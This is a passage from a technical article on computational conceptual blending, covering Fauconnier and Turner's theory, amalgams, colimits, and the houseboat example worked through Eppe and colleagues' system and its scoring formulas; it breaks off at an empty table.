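# Conceptual blending and concept combination in AI systems, and their dependence on well-formed knowledge bases

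## Conceptual blending and concept combination

Conceptual blending is the process of joining selected parts of existing concepts into a new one that has features of its own. Psychologists use the term "concept combination" for a closely related ability, forming a complex concept from simpler ones, as people do when they first hear "pet fish" or "peeled apple". People do both routinely, mostly without noticing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to get programs to do the same, partly to understand human creativity and partly to generate new ideas.

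The standard example combines "house" and "boat". In a houseboat, the house is paired with the boat and the resident with the passenger, so the new concept has a single object that people both live in and ride, and it rests on water instead of land. In a boathouse, the boat is paired with the resident, and the house becomes a shelter where the boat "lives". The two blends start from the same concepts and differ only in how the parts are paired. Goguen, a computer scientist who put blending into mathematical form, describes more blends of the pair in *Formal Notation for Conceptual Blending*. In one, the house is the passenger, as when a boat carries prefabricated houses to an island. Another is an amphibious vehicle that people can live in. Fox Harrell, who was writing a program to compute every possible blend of the two, found a stranger one, a boat to live in that transports other boats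 to live in.

### Fauconnier and Turner's theory

The theory behind most of this work comes from Gilles Fauconnier, a cognitive scientist, and Mark Turner, who began to study blending systematically in 1993. *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) introduces blending with the example of an imagined boat race. In 1993, a sailing magazine reported that the crew of a catamaran bound from San Francisco to Boston were 4.5 days ahead of the "ghost" of the clipper Northern Light, which had made the passage in 1853 in 76 days and 8 hours.

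Each voyage is an input space, the description of one of the things to be combined. Fauconnier and Turner think of input spaces as mental spaces, small and partial packets of knowledge that people put together while they think or talk. A cross-space mapping links each boat and each departure with its counterpart in the other voyage. The generic space contains what the two voyages share, a boat sailing from San Francisco to Boston. Selective projection then carries some elements into the blend, in this case both boats and the course, but not the 140 years between the voyages. In the blend, two boats leave San Francisco on the same day, and a reader at once sees a race. The blend also keeps its links to the inputs, so the reader can translate a lead of four and a half days back into a fact about how fast the two boats really sailed.

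The houseboat fits the same scheme. In *A computational framework for conceptual blending* (Eppe, Maclean and colleagues, 2018), the mapping pairs passenger with resident and riding a boat with living in a house. The generic space contains a person inside an object but does not specify what the object rests on. Projection into the blend keeps the boat's position on water and drops the house's position on land.

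The race is an example of emergent structure, which is anything true of the blend but of neither input alone. Fauconnier and Turner trace it to three processes, which Grady, Oakley and Coulson illustrate in *Blending and Metaphor* with the sentence "This surgeon is a butcher." Composition puts material from both inputs into one scene, so one person brings a butcher's methods to a surgeon's patient. Completion fills out the scene from long-term memory. It adds the idea of incompetence, because the scene resembles a familiar one in which a person does harm where the job called for care. Butchery does not supply that idea, since butchers are generally good at their work, and neither does surgery. Elaboration continues the scene in imagination, in this case to the butcher wrapping up the patient's tissue as cold cuts.

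Completion and elaboration both draw on knowledge that neither input contains, even for a simple blend like "houseboat". Fauconnier and Turner point out that people who understand the word ignore the yards of houses and the fact that boats are mainly for travel. People also know that a houseboat isn't just an ordinary moored boat that somebody has been living in. Background knowledge about houseboats excludes that reading, which the inputs and the blending operation both allow.

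A frame is a familiar package of knowledge about a kind of situation, such as buying petrol. Blends differ in where they get the frame that organises them. In the simplest networks, one input supplies the frame and the other supplies the particular people or things that fill it. In others, like the boat race, all the spaces share one frame. The inputs of a single-scope blend have different frames, and the blend keeps only one of them. A double-scope blend takes essential parts of both frames, even where they clash.

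Grady and colleagues discuss two sentences that illustrate the difference between single-scope and double-scope blends, though they do not classify them this way. In the first, the Sri Lankan ship of state has to alter course, weather stormy seas and reach a safe harbour. Events unfold as they would at sea and politics only fills the roles, so the blend is close to single-scope. The second puts the Republican politicians Trent Lott and Newt Gingrich aboard and describes a "list to the Right" that could destabilise the ship. The tilt comes from ships, but its cause is political opinion, which would not make a real ship list, so this blend is much closer to double-scope. By the same test, a houseboat is double-scope because living in it comes from houses and floating comes from boats. Fauconnier and Turner treat the types as points along a continuum, which allows for borderline cases.

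### Analogy, association and concept combination

Blending is most closely related to analogy. Someone who draws an analogy aligns two domains by their shared structure, then carries conclusions from the familiar one (the source) to the other (the target). Blending also needs that alignment, but it builds a third space, and the conclusion may arise only there. Turner and Fauconnier (1998), in *Metaphor, Metonymy, and Binding*, give the example of a joke that circulated in Washington in February 1998, during a scandal involving President Clinton: "If Clinton were the Titanic, the iceberg would sink." Clinton corresponds to the ship and the scandal to the iceberg. A plain analogy would carry over the ship's fate, and Clinton would lose the presidency, but the joke implies that he would defeat the scandal. That conclusion doesn't come from the political situation either, since Clinton merely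 seemed to be surviving. It arises only in the blend, where Clinton is a ship that the iceberg cannot sink.

Association is weaker than either, because it can suggest material for a blend but cannot determine which parts correspond. It is usually modelled as spreading activation, in which a signal starts from one concept and passes to linked concepts, fading as it goes. Veale, O'Donoghue and Keane, in *Computation and Blending*, give the example of Microsoft and Coca-Cola. Signals from both companies reach the concepts "soft" and "mass market", which suggests that the two have something in common. Working out that Netscape stands to Microsoft as Pepsi stands to Coca-Cola takes a further step, structure mapping, which matches whole patterns of relations, one element to one element.

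Psychologists who study concept combination usually ask how people interpret a phrase made up of a modifier and a head noun, which names the kind of thing. An "elephant tie", in an example from Wisniewski and Gentner (1991), might be a tie that circus elephants wear or a tie with a picture of an elephant on it. Blending theorists make the larger claim that the same operation produces such phrases, metaphors, jokes, rituals and counterfactual reasoning.

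Fauconnier and Turner extend the claim even to "red pencil", which looks like a simple combination of two meanings. The phrase can mean a pencil painted red on the outside, one that leaves a red mark or, in the right setting, one that somebody keeps for recording deficits. Similarly, the dolphin is a possible victim when "dolphin-safe" describes tuna, but a guard when it describes divers who hunt for mines under the protection of dolphins. They argue that the words only prompt the hearer, who has to find the scenario elsewhere. If so, a program that has definitions of "red" and "pencil" but no information about what people do with pencils will miss most of these readings.

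### Inherited, emergent and cancelled properties

*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to classify the properties of concepts combined in phrases. An inherited property already belongs to one of the parts, as an apple on a toothpick is red because apples are red. An emergent property belongs to the combination but to neither part. An apple on a toothpick is unstable, though people don't normally think of apples or toothpicks as unstable. "Delicious" would not be emergent, since apples are delicious without the toothpick. A cancelled property belongs to a part but is lost in the combination, as crispness is in a rotten apple. A peeled apple has all three kinds, since it is still round (inherited), newly white (emergent) and no longer red (cancelled).

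In three experiments, Springer and Murphy (1992), in *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination*, found that people confirmed that peeled apples are white more easily than that they are round, even when the words were presented very quickly. Whiteness emerges from the combination, whereas roundness is a property of apples in general. The experiments in *Relevance and Feature Accessibility in Combined Concepts* reversed that advantage by giving readers a paragraph of context in which properties like roundness mattered. The emergent property is therefore probably easier to access because it is usually the relevant one, the reason for mentioning the peeling at all. These results count against simple models in which people first retrieve the properties of each concept and then combine them.

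The labels also depend on how one describes the parts. If the description of "apple" contains only the colour red, the whiteness of a peeled apple is emergent. If it includes a red skin over white flesh, and the description of "peeled" includes the removal of the skin, whiteness follows from the inputs by a short inference. The difference hardly matters to a human reader, but it determines whether a program has produced something new or repeated what somebody entered.

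### Combinational creativity

Blending, analogy and the more inventive kinds of concept combination belong to what the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls combinational creativity, which produces unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example, and so is a collage. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity in general as the ability to generate ideas that are valuable and new, at least to whoever has them. Boden's other two kinds are exploratory creativity, which follows the rules of an accepted style or theory to see what they allow, and transformational creativity, which changes one of the rules. For example, chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and August Kekulé had to give up that assumption before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

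Boden thought combinational creativity was the easiest kind for people and the hardest for computers. A program can combine stored concepts indefinitely, but most of the results will be worthless, and recognising the good ones takes a rich store of knowledge about the world. To appreciate Macbeth's line "Sleep that knits up the ravelled sleeve of care," for example, a reader must know that knitting can mend a garment as well as make one, and that a worried mind needs mending. In 2009 Boden judged that no AI system had a stock of concepts rich enough for this. Her assessment predates language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and is now of historical interest.

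One of the best programs Boden could point to was JAPE, which makes up punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." JAPE drew on an extended version of WordNet, a dictionary of more than 30,000 units connected by links such as "part of" and "opposite of". WordNet alone was not enough, so the programmer supplied a good part of the wit in advance by adding spelling, sound, grammatical class and syllable counts, and by writing rules for what makes a word suitable in each type of riddle.

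### Knowledge bases, ontologies and semantic networks

WordNet is a semantic network, a graph in which each node stands for a concept or a word and each link for a relation between two of them. A knowledge base is the more general thing: a store of explicit statements about concepts, in a form that a program can search and reason over. A very small one about boats might contain these:

- A boat is a vehicle.
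- A boat is on water.
- A passenger rides a boat.
- A hull is part of a boat.

A semantic network represents this as a node for "boat" with four links to other nodes. An ontology sets the vocabulary for such statements. It lists the kinds of things there are (persons, objects, and media such as land and water) and the relations that may hold between them, for instance that only a person can ride or live in an object. These rules can determine whether a blend is possible. If only persons can live in objects, a boat cannot live in a boathouse, so Goguen had to add a device that allows the boat to be treated as a person.

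A program does not understand the words in its knowledge base. Goguen notes that one could change every name in such a description without changing its formal meaning, and Veale and colleagues likewise note that a concept in a semantic network has no meaning apart from its links. A program therefore has only the stated facts and what follows from them. In *Towards a Computational- and Algorithmic-Level Account of Concept Blending*, Besold, Kühnberger and Plaza (2017) give sample descriptions of a horse as a mammal that has legs and a torso and can walk, and of a dog as a mammal that has a tail and drools. The dog's description deliberately leaves out legs, since they note that a formal description of a real-world concept usually takes one partial view among several. A program comparing the two descriptions will therefore not find legs among the shared features.

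### What a program has to settle

Fauconnier and Turner's theory describes blends after people have made them. Besold and colleagues complain that it mostly leaves out what a programmer needs to know: how a mind retrieves the input spaces, selects elements and transfers them to the blend, and handles contradictions between those elements. The theory's criteria for a good blend, called the optimality principles, are also informal. Veale and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the theory, worry that with so many spaces to fill, an analyst can make an explanation fit almost any example. They see a computer model as a remedy because the analyst must then state explicitly all the knowledge that a given blend requires.

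Selecting which features enter a blend shows how much has to be made explicit for a program. Anyone who knows what a houseboat is can explain in hindsight that the blend keeps the boat's location on water and drops the house's location on land. A program that has no concept of a houseboat needs a rule or number that leads to that choice, and someone has to supply it unless the program can learn it.

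Retrieval is harder still. Eppe and colleagues stress that, in the theory, people build mental spaces for the occasion. The concept "house" has no fixed content, since a house in a poor country has different properties from one in a rich city district. Many blending programs skip this step and start with two finished inputs. Somebody has already chosen house and boat from all possible concepts and described each as an object with a person in it, resting on something. If the description of the house had instead covered its price, roof and number of rooms, very little of it would have matched the boat. When a program produces a houseboat, one therefore has to ask who or what supplied the inputs and how much of the houseboat they already contained.

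## Amalgams: combining concepts written in logic

Amalgams formally define which parts of two concept descriptions can go into a combination. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which programs solve new problems by adapting solutions to old ones. Often no single old solution is enough. For example, a trip planner that needs a route from A to C may have one stored trip from A to B and another from B to C. *Amalgams* (Ontañón and Plaza, 2010) defined an operation that joins two solutions even if they partly contradict each other. Blending researchers adopted it because it specifies exactly how much content each input may lose.

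### Generalising and unifying descriptions

The operation needs a formal language in which one can tell whether one description subsumes another, meaning that it is more general. "A German vehicle" subsumes "a German minivan" because every German minivan is a German vehicle. The notation I₁ ⊑ I₂ means that I₁ is more general than or equal to I₂, so the description with less information is on the left.

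Anti-unification finds the most specific description that covers two others. Formally, G = I₁ ⊓ I₂ if G ⊑ I₁ and G ⊑ I₂, and nothing strictly more specific than G meets both conditions. For a red French sedan and a blue German minivan, G is a coloured European car, if the language has those general terms.

Unification finds the most general description that contains everything in two given descriptions. Formally, U = I₁ ⊔ I₂ if I₁ ⊑ U and I₂ ⊑ U, and nothing strictly more general than U meets both conditions. "A red vehicle" and "a German minivan" unify to "a red German minivan". The French sedan and the German minivan do not unify, since no vehicle is both French and German.

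To make an amalgam, one generalises the inputs until they no longer conflict and then unifies what is left. Ontañón and Plaza define the amalgams of two descriptions a and b as the set

{ φ | φ = a′ ⊔ b′ for some a′ ∈ ι(a, b) and some b′ ∈ ι(b, a) }

Here ι(a, b) contains the generalisations of a that can take part in an amalgam with b. It consists of the most specific generalisations of a that unify with b, together with every description that lies between one of these and a.

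Work on blending mostly uses a simpler definition, which appears in Besold and Plaza, in *Generalize and Blend*, and again in Eppe and colleagues. A description A is an amalgam of I₁ and I₂, with G = I₁ ⊓ I₂, if there are generalisations I₁′ and I₂′ such that

G ⊑ I₁′ ⊑ I₁,  G ⊑ I₂′ ⊑ I₂  and  A = I₁′ ⊔ I₂′

Eppe and colleagues also require A to be consistent. In blending terms, I₁ and I₂ are the input spaces, G is the generic space and A is the blend.

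The two definitions give different results when the inputs don't conflict. Under the original formula, neither input needs generalising, so the only amalgam is their unification. The simpler definition also allows amalgams that leave out part of an input, even though no conflict requires it.

### How many amalgams there are

A red German sedan is one amalgam of a red French sedan and a blue German minivan. It results from generalising the first car to a red European sedan and the second to a coloured German car, then unifying the two generalisations. Each of the three attributes can come from either car, so there are 2³ = 8 full descriptions, including the two inputs.

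| | French sedan | French minivan | German sedan | German minivan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | first input | new | new | new |
| Blue | new | new | new | second input |

These eight amalgams are maximal, meaning that no other consistent amalgam contains more information. Including vaguer results, such as "a red European car", raises the total to 3³ = 27, because each attribute then has three possible outcomes (one car's value, the other's or the general term).

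With n differing attributes there are 2ⁿ full descriptions, of which 2ⁿ − 2 are new. Ten attributes give 1,022 new descriptions and twenty give 1,048,574, so a program that lists them all soon needs some way to choose among them.

None of the six new cars has any emergent structure. Every property comes from one input or the other, and whoever chose the three attributes and their values fixed all eight results before the program ran. That person also matched the attributes, colour with colour and origin with origin. A house and a boat don't come already matched, so a program has to determine whether the boat corresponds to the house or to the person living in it before it can check for conflicts.

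### Blends as colimits

Goguen's mathematical account of blending, which is older than amalgams, represents each concept as a theory with sorts (kinds of thing), constants (particular things), relations and axioms. A mapping between two theories, called a morphism, sends sorts to sorts, constants to constants and relations to relations. If the morphism covers the whole of the first theory, it also maps every axiom to a statement that holds in the second.

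The blend is then roughly a colimit, which amounts to gluing the two theories together. If two street plans include the same avenue, gluing them along it gives a plan with every street from both, the avenue only once, and no new streets. In blending, the generic space determines which parts are glued together. Goguen's generic theory for the houseboat contains an object, a person and the fact that the person uses the object. One mapping takes it to the house theory and another to the boat theory, and together they encode the usual pairings (house with boat, resident with passenger, "live in" with "ride"). After gluing, there is one object, one person and one relation, "live&ride".

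Let f: G → I₁ and g: G → I₂ be the mappings from the generic space to the inputs. A candidate blend is a theory B with mappings i: I₁ → B and j: I₂ → B such that both routes from G to B agree, i∘f = j∘g. The colimit, also called a pushout for a diagram of this shape, is a candidate B such that, for any candidate B′ with mappings i′ and j′, there is exactly one mapping u: B → B′ with u∘i = i′ and u∘j = j′. This condition keeps unnecessary material out of B.

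An ordinary colimit does not produce a houseboat, because it keeps too much of the inputs. Goguen's first version of the generic theory also contained a medium, which one mapping sent to land and the other to water. The colimit would then make land and water the same thing, although they belong to the fixed data that every mapping has to preserve. Removing the medium from the generic theory solves that problem, but the colimit still keeps "on land" from the house and "on water" from the boat. As the house and the boat are now a single object, the result is the amphibious vehicle that people can live in. To get a houseboat, the mapping from the house into the blend has to be partial, meaning that it is defined on only some of the input, so that it can leave out the axiom about land.

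Another reason the boathouse needs partial mappings is that the generic object becomes the boathouse in the blend when mapped through the house, but the boat when mapped through the boat. The mapping from the generic space to the blend can't send the object to both, so it has to leave the object out.

A further problem is that all colimits of the same diagram are identical except for names, while two concepts can have several different blends. In a set of slides, Goguen (2000) rejected the ordinary pushout for this reason and listed four different maximal blends of "house" and "boat". He proposed ordering partial mappings instead, so that one mapping is below another if the two agree but the lower one covers less. Two routes that had to be equal must now satisfy a condition on this order, and "exactly one mapping" becomes "a largest mapping". The result, called a 3/2-pushout or near pushout,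 can exist in several incomparable versions.

In *A Uniform Model of Computational Conceptual Blending*, Schorlemmer and Plaza (2019) note that programs existed for computing ordinary colimits but not for this ordered kind. Amalgams avoid this problem because a partial mapping from the house concept is the same as a total mapping from a smaller version that omits the axiom about land. A program can therefore generalise the inputs first and then compute an ordinary colimit. Schorlemmer and Plaza prove that the two approaches are essentially equivalent. If the mappings out of the generic space are total, every amalgam is a near pushout under a mild condition on the formal language. The converse needs stronger conditions, which some languages don't meet.

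Their proof uses a more permissive kind of amalgam than the simple definition above. For example, suppose two icons each show two human silhouettes with an arrow between them, which points right in one icon and left in the other. One amalgam has two arrows, a right-pointing one beside the left silhouette and a left-pointing one beside the right silhouette. To include both arrows, each input must lose the link between one silhouette and its arrow. These links appear in both icons, so they belong to the generic space, and the simple definition requires each input to keep everything in the generic space. The implemented systems for logical theories that Schorlemmer and Plaza describe all use the simple, bounded kind, so they cannot produce blends like this one unless someone supplies a smaller generic space.

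It is also unclear whether a blend has to be a colimit of any kind. Diaconescu (2017), in *3/2-Institutions*, treats this as an open question and suggests that colimits have more to do with whether a blend is optimal than with whether something is a blend.

### The workflow of Eppe and colleagues

The European research project COINVENT (Concept Invention Theory), which began in 2013, combined Goguen's account with amalgams and built software on that basis, including the system of Eppe and colleagues. That system takes as input two specifications in CASL, a general-purpose language for writing logical theories. Each specification has sorts, operators (just constants in the houseboat example), predicates and axioms. Each of these elements has a priority, a whole number that represents its importance. Background vocabulary has priority 0.

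The system first looks for what the inputs share. It treats two elements as the same only if they have the same name, so it matches elements across specifications by renaming them, for instance "passenger" to "resident". It starts with high-priority elements.

A predicate can take the name of another predicate only if their argument types match, and the same goes for operators, which restricts these renamings a great deal. The house specification has a predicate liveIn, which relates a Person to a House, and the boat specification has ride, which relates a Person to a Boat. Once the sort Boat is renamed House, the two match. But if the boat specification had expressed the same fact as carries(boat, passenger), the predicate would take a Boat first and a Person second, and no renaming could turn it into liveIn. The houseboat would then lose its central correspondence because of a choice most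 people would regard as a matter of wording.

After renaming, the system deletes elements that only one specification has, starting with those of low priority, until the two specifications are identical. The result is the generic space. The system must delete an axiom before the predicates and constants in it, and must delete these before their sorts. Because logical equivalence is undecidable in general, the system checks whether two axioms are the same by putting both into a standard form and comparing the text. If two authors state the same fact in sufficiently different ways, the system may therefore fail to match their axioms.

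The system uses answer set programming to search the many possible sequences of renamings and removals. In this method, the programmer describes what counts as a solution instead of how to find one. A solver returns every set of statements that satisfies the rules and contains only statements they justify. For example, given the rules "p unless q" and "q unless p", it returns two answers, one containing p and the other q. In the blending system, the rules specify when each renaming or removal is possible and what it changes. Each answer is a complete sequence of these steps that leads to a generic space.

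The blend usually requires fewer removals than the generic space does. For each answer, the system therefore takes intermediate versions of the inputs, with all the renamings but only some of the removals, and computes their colimit with a program called the Heterogeneous Tool Set. Theorem provers then check the colimit for contradictions. The system starts with the versions that have had the least removed, stops when it finds a consistent colimit, and scores it.

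### The houseboat, step by step

Eppe and colleagues print the two specifications in full. They contain the following elements, all with equal priority.

| | House | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts | Medium, Object; House and Person are kinds of Object | Medium, Object; Boat and Person are kinds of Object |
| Constants | house, resident, land | boat, passenger, water |
| Predicates | liveIn(Person, House), on(Object, Medium) | ride(Person, Boat), on(Object, Medium) |
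| Axioms | liveIn(resident, house), on(house, land) | ride(passenger, boat), on(boat, water) |

All the renamings for the houseboat take place in the boat specification. The sort has to change first because of the rule about types.

1. Rename the sort Boat to House.
2. Rename the constant boat to house.
3. Rename passenger to resident.
4. Rename the predicate ride to liveIn.

The removals then affect both specifications.

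5. Remove on(house, land) from House.
6. Remove land from House.
7. Remove the axiom about water from Boat. It began as on(boat, water) and is now on(house, water).
8. Remove water from Boat.

The published description omits step 6, but the step must have taken place, because the printed generic space contains no land. It contains a resident who lives in a house, and a relation "on" that applies to nothing.

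The system blends House after step 5 with Boat after step 4. Their colimit has one object, which is on water and has one occupant. The constant land remains but appears in no axiom. (The printed blend mistakenly has the resident live in "house", a constant the blend no longer has, instead of "boat".) Besold and colleagues would classify this as an asymmetric amalgam, in which only one input is generalised. They regard such amalgams as a model of analogy, with the unchanged input as the target. Here the target is the boat, which gains a resident.

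Eppe and colleagues explain that the house loses its land because an object cannot be on land and on water at the same time. But neither printed specification includes this constraint as an axiom, and the predicate "on" can hold of one object and several media. From these axioms alone, a theorem prover would find no inconsistency in an object that is on both. Since the search begins with the versions that have lost least, it would stop at the amphibious vehicle. To get a houseboat, someone has to add the missing axiom to either the inputs or the background vocabulary.

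With that axiom in place, one of the two facts must be dropped, but the specifications give no reason to prefer water. Replacing house with boat, resident with passenger, land with water, liveIn with ride, and the sort House with Boat turns the first specification into the second. With equal priorities, a procedure that considers only their form must therefore treat a home on water and a home on land alike, and the system's scores do not distinguish them either. The version on land is also a possible blend, which Besold and colleagues mention as a boat that serves as a shelter on land.

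The same symmetry allows too much renaming. Land and water are both constants of the sort Medium, so the printed rules allow the system to rename water to land. The specifications are then identical, nothing needs to be removed, and the "blend" is an ordinary house. This is only one possible answer, because the system can end the renaming phase early. But the printed inputs do not distinguish the correspondences that produce a houseboat from the one between water and land, which produces an ordinary house.

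### The boathouse

The renamings for the boathouse take place in the house specification. The sort Person becomes Boat, and the resident becomes the boat. The predicate liveIn then relates a Boat to a House, and its axiom puts the boat in the house.

Eppe and colleagues mention "some other minor generalisations" without listing them, but one can infer them from what the printed result lacks. The boat specification has lost the axiom ride(passenger, boat), then the predicate ride and the constant passenger, and finally the sort Person. Both axioms about media remain. They don't conflict even if land and water exclude each other, because the house and the boat are still two objects. The house is on land, the boat is on water, and the boat lives in the house.

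The boathouse blend can keep the passenger without contradiction. In Goguen's version, the passenger rides the boat that lives in the house. Dropping the passenger gives a tidier concept, closer to what people mean by "boathouse", but a consistency check cannot test for either quality.

The first renaming also conflicts with the printed rules, which let a sort take a name from the other specification only if its old name does not occur there. Person does occur in the boat specification, and the system cannot delete it first because removals come after renamings. Read literally, the rules therefore exclude the boathouse. The program presumably applies a looser version, since Eppe and colleagues report the boathouse as one of its results.

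### A lemma about lists

The houseboat is mainly an illustration, and a mathematical example from the same work gives a better idea of what the method can do. It involves two standard functions for reversing a list. The first, rev, reverses everything after the first element and then puts that element at the end. The second, qrev, moves the elements one at a time onto a second list, which starts out empty. Proving by induction that they give the same result is hard without an auxiliary lemma, and finding such lemmas is a well-known problem in automated theorem proving.

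Eppe and colleagues blended a theory of lists with a theory of natural numbers. The numbers have a similar pair of functions, sum and qsum, which both add up all the numbers from a given one down to zero, and the specification already included the lemma that connects them:

plus(sum(x), y) = qsum(x, y)

The system found seven renamings, including sum to rev, qsum to qrev and plus to app, the function that joins two lists. In the highest-scoring consistent blend, the lemma became

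app(rev(x), y) = qrev(x, y)

This is true of lists, and it is a lemma that makes the proof go through.

The result is more impressive than a houseboat because the new statement is useful and nobody had written it into the theory of lists. But people first had to see how numbers resemble lists and rewrite one input accordingly before the program could work out the details. The function that builds numbers takes one argument (the previous number), while the function that builds lists takes two (an element and the rest of the list), so the rule about argument types blocked the central correspondence. Eppe and colleagues therefore treated numbers as lists of one repeated element, which gave the number-building function a second argument.

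### Description logics and axiom weakening

Deleting whole axioms is a crude way to generalise. When the house loses on(house, land), it also loses the information that it rests on anything at all. Description logics, the languages behind most ontologies on the web, allow smaller steps. They build a concept out of named concepts and relations, so one might describe a house as

Object and (home of some Person) and (on some Land)

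If the ontology states that land is a kind of medium, a program can generalise the last part of the house's description to "on some Medium" instead of deleting it. A boat might be "Object and (carries some Person) and (on some Water)". Unification in such a language joins the descriptions with "and". Combining the generalised house with the unchanged boat gives an object that is home to a person, carries a person and is on water. The phrase "on some Medium" is redundant because water is a medium.

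Schorlemmer and Plaza describe a system by Confalonieri and colleagues that computes amalgams of this sort in EL++, a description logic with limited expressive power. It also uses answer set programming, but its generalisation steps follow the hierarchy of concepts in the ontology. No method for EL++ can ensure that each step leads to something strictly more general, offers only finitely many options and misses no generalisation. The system does not guarantee finding every generalisation, and it limits how deeply descriptions can be nested, so it may miss some blends.

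Generalising the inputs in advance does not always prevent a contradiction in the blend. Confalonieri and Kutz (2019), in *Blending under deconstruction*, use the example of a chef who combines seafood spaghetti with ceviche, a Peruvian dish of raw fish cured in lime juice. A naive combination contains seafood that is both raw and cooked. A cook would immediately drop "cooked", but a program with two large ontologies may detect the contradiction only when it computes the blend, and then has to repair the result.

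Confalonieri and Kutz propose axiom weakening for such repairs. When an axiom contributes to a contradiction, the program replaces it with a weaker one that follows from it. Axioms in an ontology typically have the form "every C is a D", so there are two ways to weaken them. Suppose a faulty blend contains both "every houseboat is on land" and "every houseboat is on water". The program can make the second half of the axiom about land more general, as in "every houseboat is on some medium", or make the first half more specific, as in "every houseboat in dry dock is on land". Either change removes the contradiction for houseboats afloat and keeps more information than deleting the axiom would.

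How much more weakening preserves than deletion depends on the ontology's vocabulary. If the ontology has no concept between "land" and "anything", such as "medium", the first kind of weakening does little more than delete the axiom. The second kind needs a concept such as "in dry dock". Weakening also does not determine which axiom to change, since a program could just as well weaken the one about water. Confalonieri and Kutz also discuss a variant that draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups reach joint decisions, but it still needs preferences as input.

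### Progress and open problems

By 2019 the mathematics of amalgams was well developed, but testing lagged far behind. Eppe and colleagues acknowledge that their examples fall far short of a solid empirical evaluation, and they leave testing the system on large numbers of definitions from public ontologies to future work. Their examples show that the workflow can reproduce known blends, and occasionally find a useful statement, when its developers prepare the inputs, but not how often it would produce anything worthwhile from descriptions that other people wrote for other purposes.

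Finding the generic space automatically was an advance, since Confalonieri and Kutz note that people usually supply it by hand. Diaconescu objects that the COINVENT approach lacks a proper account of what its theories mean. Consistency depends on meaning, because a theory is consistent if some possible situation makes all its axioms true. The existing mathematics for such situations assumes total mappings, so it must be extended to cover partial ones.

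Even a perfect consistency check would leave most of the work of selecting blends undone. Confalonieri and Kutz observe that most ways of combining two ontologies lead to undesirable blends. Some are contradictory, and a theorem prover can reject them. Others contain too little information to form a coherent concept, or combine the wrong ideas for the purpose at hand, but they pass a consistency check just as the houseboat does.

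## How a system scores and chooses blends

Two inputs usually have many consistent blends, most of them useless. If the inputs are a house and a boat, one such blend is the generic space, which meets the definition of an amalgam but contains little more than a person in some object. Another keeps everything from both inputs without merging any of it, leaving a house with a resident next to a boat with a passenger. Whether other blends are useful depends on the purpose. Eppe and colleagues find a ship that carries houses "not very convincing", but it would suit a company that delivers prefabricated houses. A program that has to pick one blend therefore needs explicit criteria, and several programs take theirs from Fauconnier and Turner's optimality principles.

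### The optimality principles

Eppe and colleagues describe seven principles:

- Topology: things in the blend keep the relations that their counterparts have in the inputs.
- Pattern completion: a familiar pattern fills out the blend, such as a container with something inside it.
- Integration: the blend forms a single scene that people can think about as a unit.
- Vital relations: the blend contains, in compressed form, important relations such as cause, time and identity.
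- Web: people can work with the blend without losing track of its links to the inputs.
- Unpacking: people who see only the blend can work out what went into it.
- Relevance: everything in the blend is there for a reason.

*Goal-Driven Conceptual Blending*, by Li, Zook and colleagues, includes an eighth criterion, human scale, which favours scenes that people can easily take in.

The principles can conflict. Unpacking is easiest when the blend keeps much of both inputs, but relevance may require dropping much of that material, such as the number of rooms in the house. Fauconnier and Turner qualify most of the principles with "other things being equal" and don't say how much of one to give up for another, so a program has to set these trade-offs numerically.

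### Turning principles into numbers

Eppe and colleagues score blends with three measures, all based on the priorities that the inputs' author assigns. Each element of the blend receives the sum of the priorities of the elements it comes from. If "ride" and "liveIn" each have priority 1 and the blend merges them, the merged predicate has priority 2.

Let c be a blend of n inputs, s₁ and s₂ the generalised inputs when there are two, and k(e) the number of inputs that contribute to element e. Then

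infoValue(c) = Σ prio(e), summed over all elements e of c

compression(c) = Σ prio(e) · k(e)/n

imbalance(c) = |infoValue(s₁) − infoValue(s₂)| / 2

value(c) = infoValue(c) + compression(c) − imbalance(c) if c is consistent, and 0 otherwise

When a system blends two inputs, each merged element adds its full priority to the compression score, and each unmerged element adds half its priority. The system has to calculate the imbalance penalty from the generalised inputs, because the original inputs would give every blend of the same pair the same penalty.

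Eppe and colleagues connect the information value with the principles of unpacking, web and integration, and they connect compression with the principle of vital relations. The imbalance penalty corresponds to none of the seven principles. It favours blends that draw on both inputs, as double-scope blends do. The other three principles, topology, pattern completion and relevance, have no measure of their own.

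The details of the formulas came partly from trial and error. Eppe and colleagues tried giving a merged element the higher of the two priorities, but this rewarded compression too little. Taking the product instead rewarded it too much. They also halved the imbalance penalty because the full difference was less useful. This is a sensible way to develop a program, but it means that the developers' view of which blends are good helped shape the formula that ranks them.

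### Scoring the houseboat

Eppe and colleagues publish no scores for the houseboat, so the figures below come from applying their formulas to the specifications they print, with every element at priority 1. Each specification has eleven elements: four sorts (Medium, Object, Person, and House or Boat), three constants, two predicates and two axioms.

The plain union of the two specifications merges only the elements that already share a name, which are the sorts Medium, Object and Person and the predicate "on". These four elements have priority 2 each, and the other fourteen have priority 1. The information value is 8 + 14 = 22 and the compression is 8 + 7 = 15. The union removes nothing from either input, so the imbalance is 0 and the value is 37.

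The houseboat merges nine pairs, with a total priority of 18: all four sorts, the house with the boat, the resident with the passenger, both predicates, and the axiom about the occupant. Three elements remain unmerged: land, water, and the axiom that the boat is on water. The information value is 18 + 3 = 21 and the compression is 18 + 1.5 = 19.5. The house has lost one axiom, which leaves it with ten elements against the boat's eleven, so the imbalance is 0.5. The blend's value is 21 + 19.5 − 0.5 = 40.

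The houseboat therefore wins, but only because of compression. Its information value is one point lower than the union's, even though that measure is supposed to support integration and Eppe and colleagues use the union as their example of poor integration. The result also depends on adding the priorities of merged elements. If merged elements took the higher priority instead, the union would score 18 + 11 = 29 and the houseboat 12 + 10.5 − 0.5 = 22.

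With two inputs and equal priorities, the formula simplifies. Let a and b be the numbers of elements kept from the two inputs, and m the number of merged pairs. The information value is a + b, the compression is (a + b)/2 + m, and the imbalance is |a − b|/2. The value is therefore

value = a + b + min(a, b) + m

Removing an element always lowers this value, and merging a pair always raises it. A blend that keeps every element and merges every pair therefore scores highest, and only the consistency check can rule it out.

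| Blend | Kept from house (a) | Kept from boat (b) | Smaller of the two | Merged pairs (m) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
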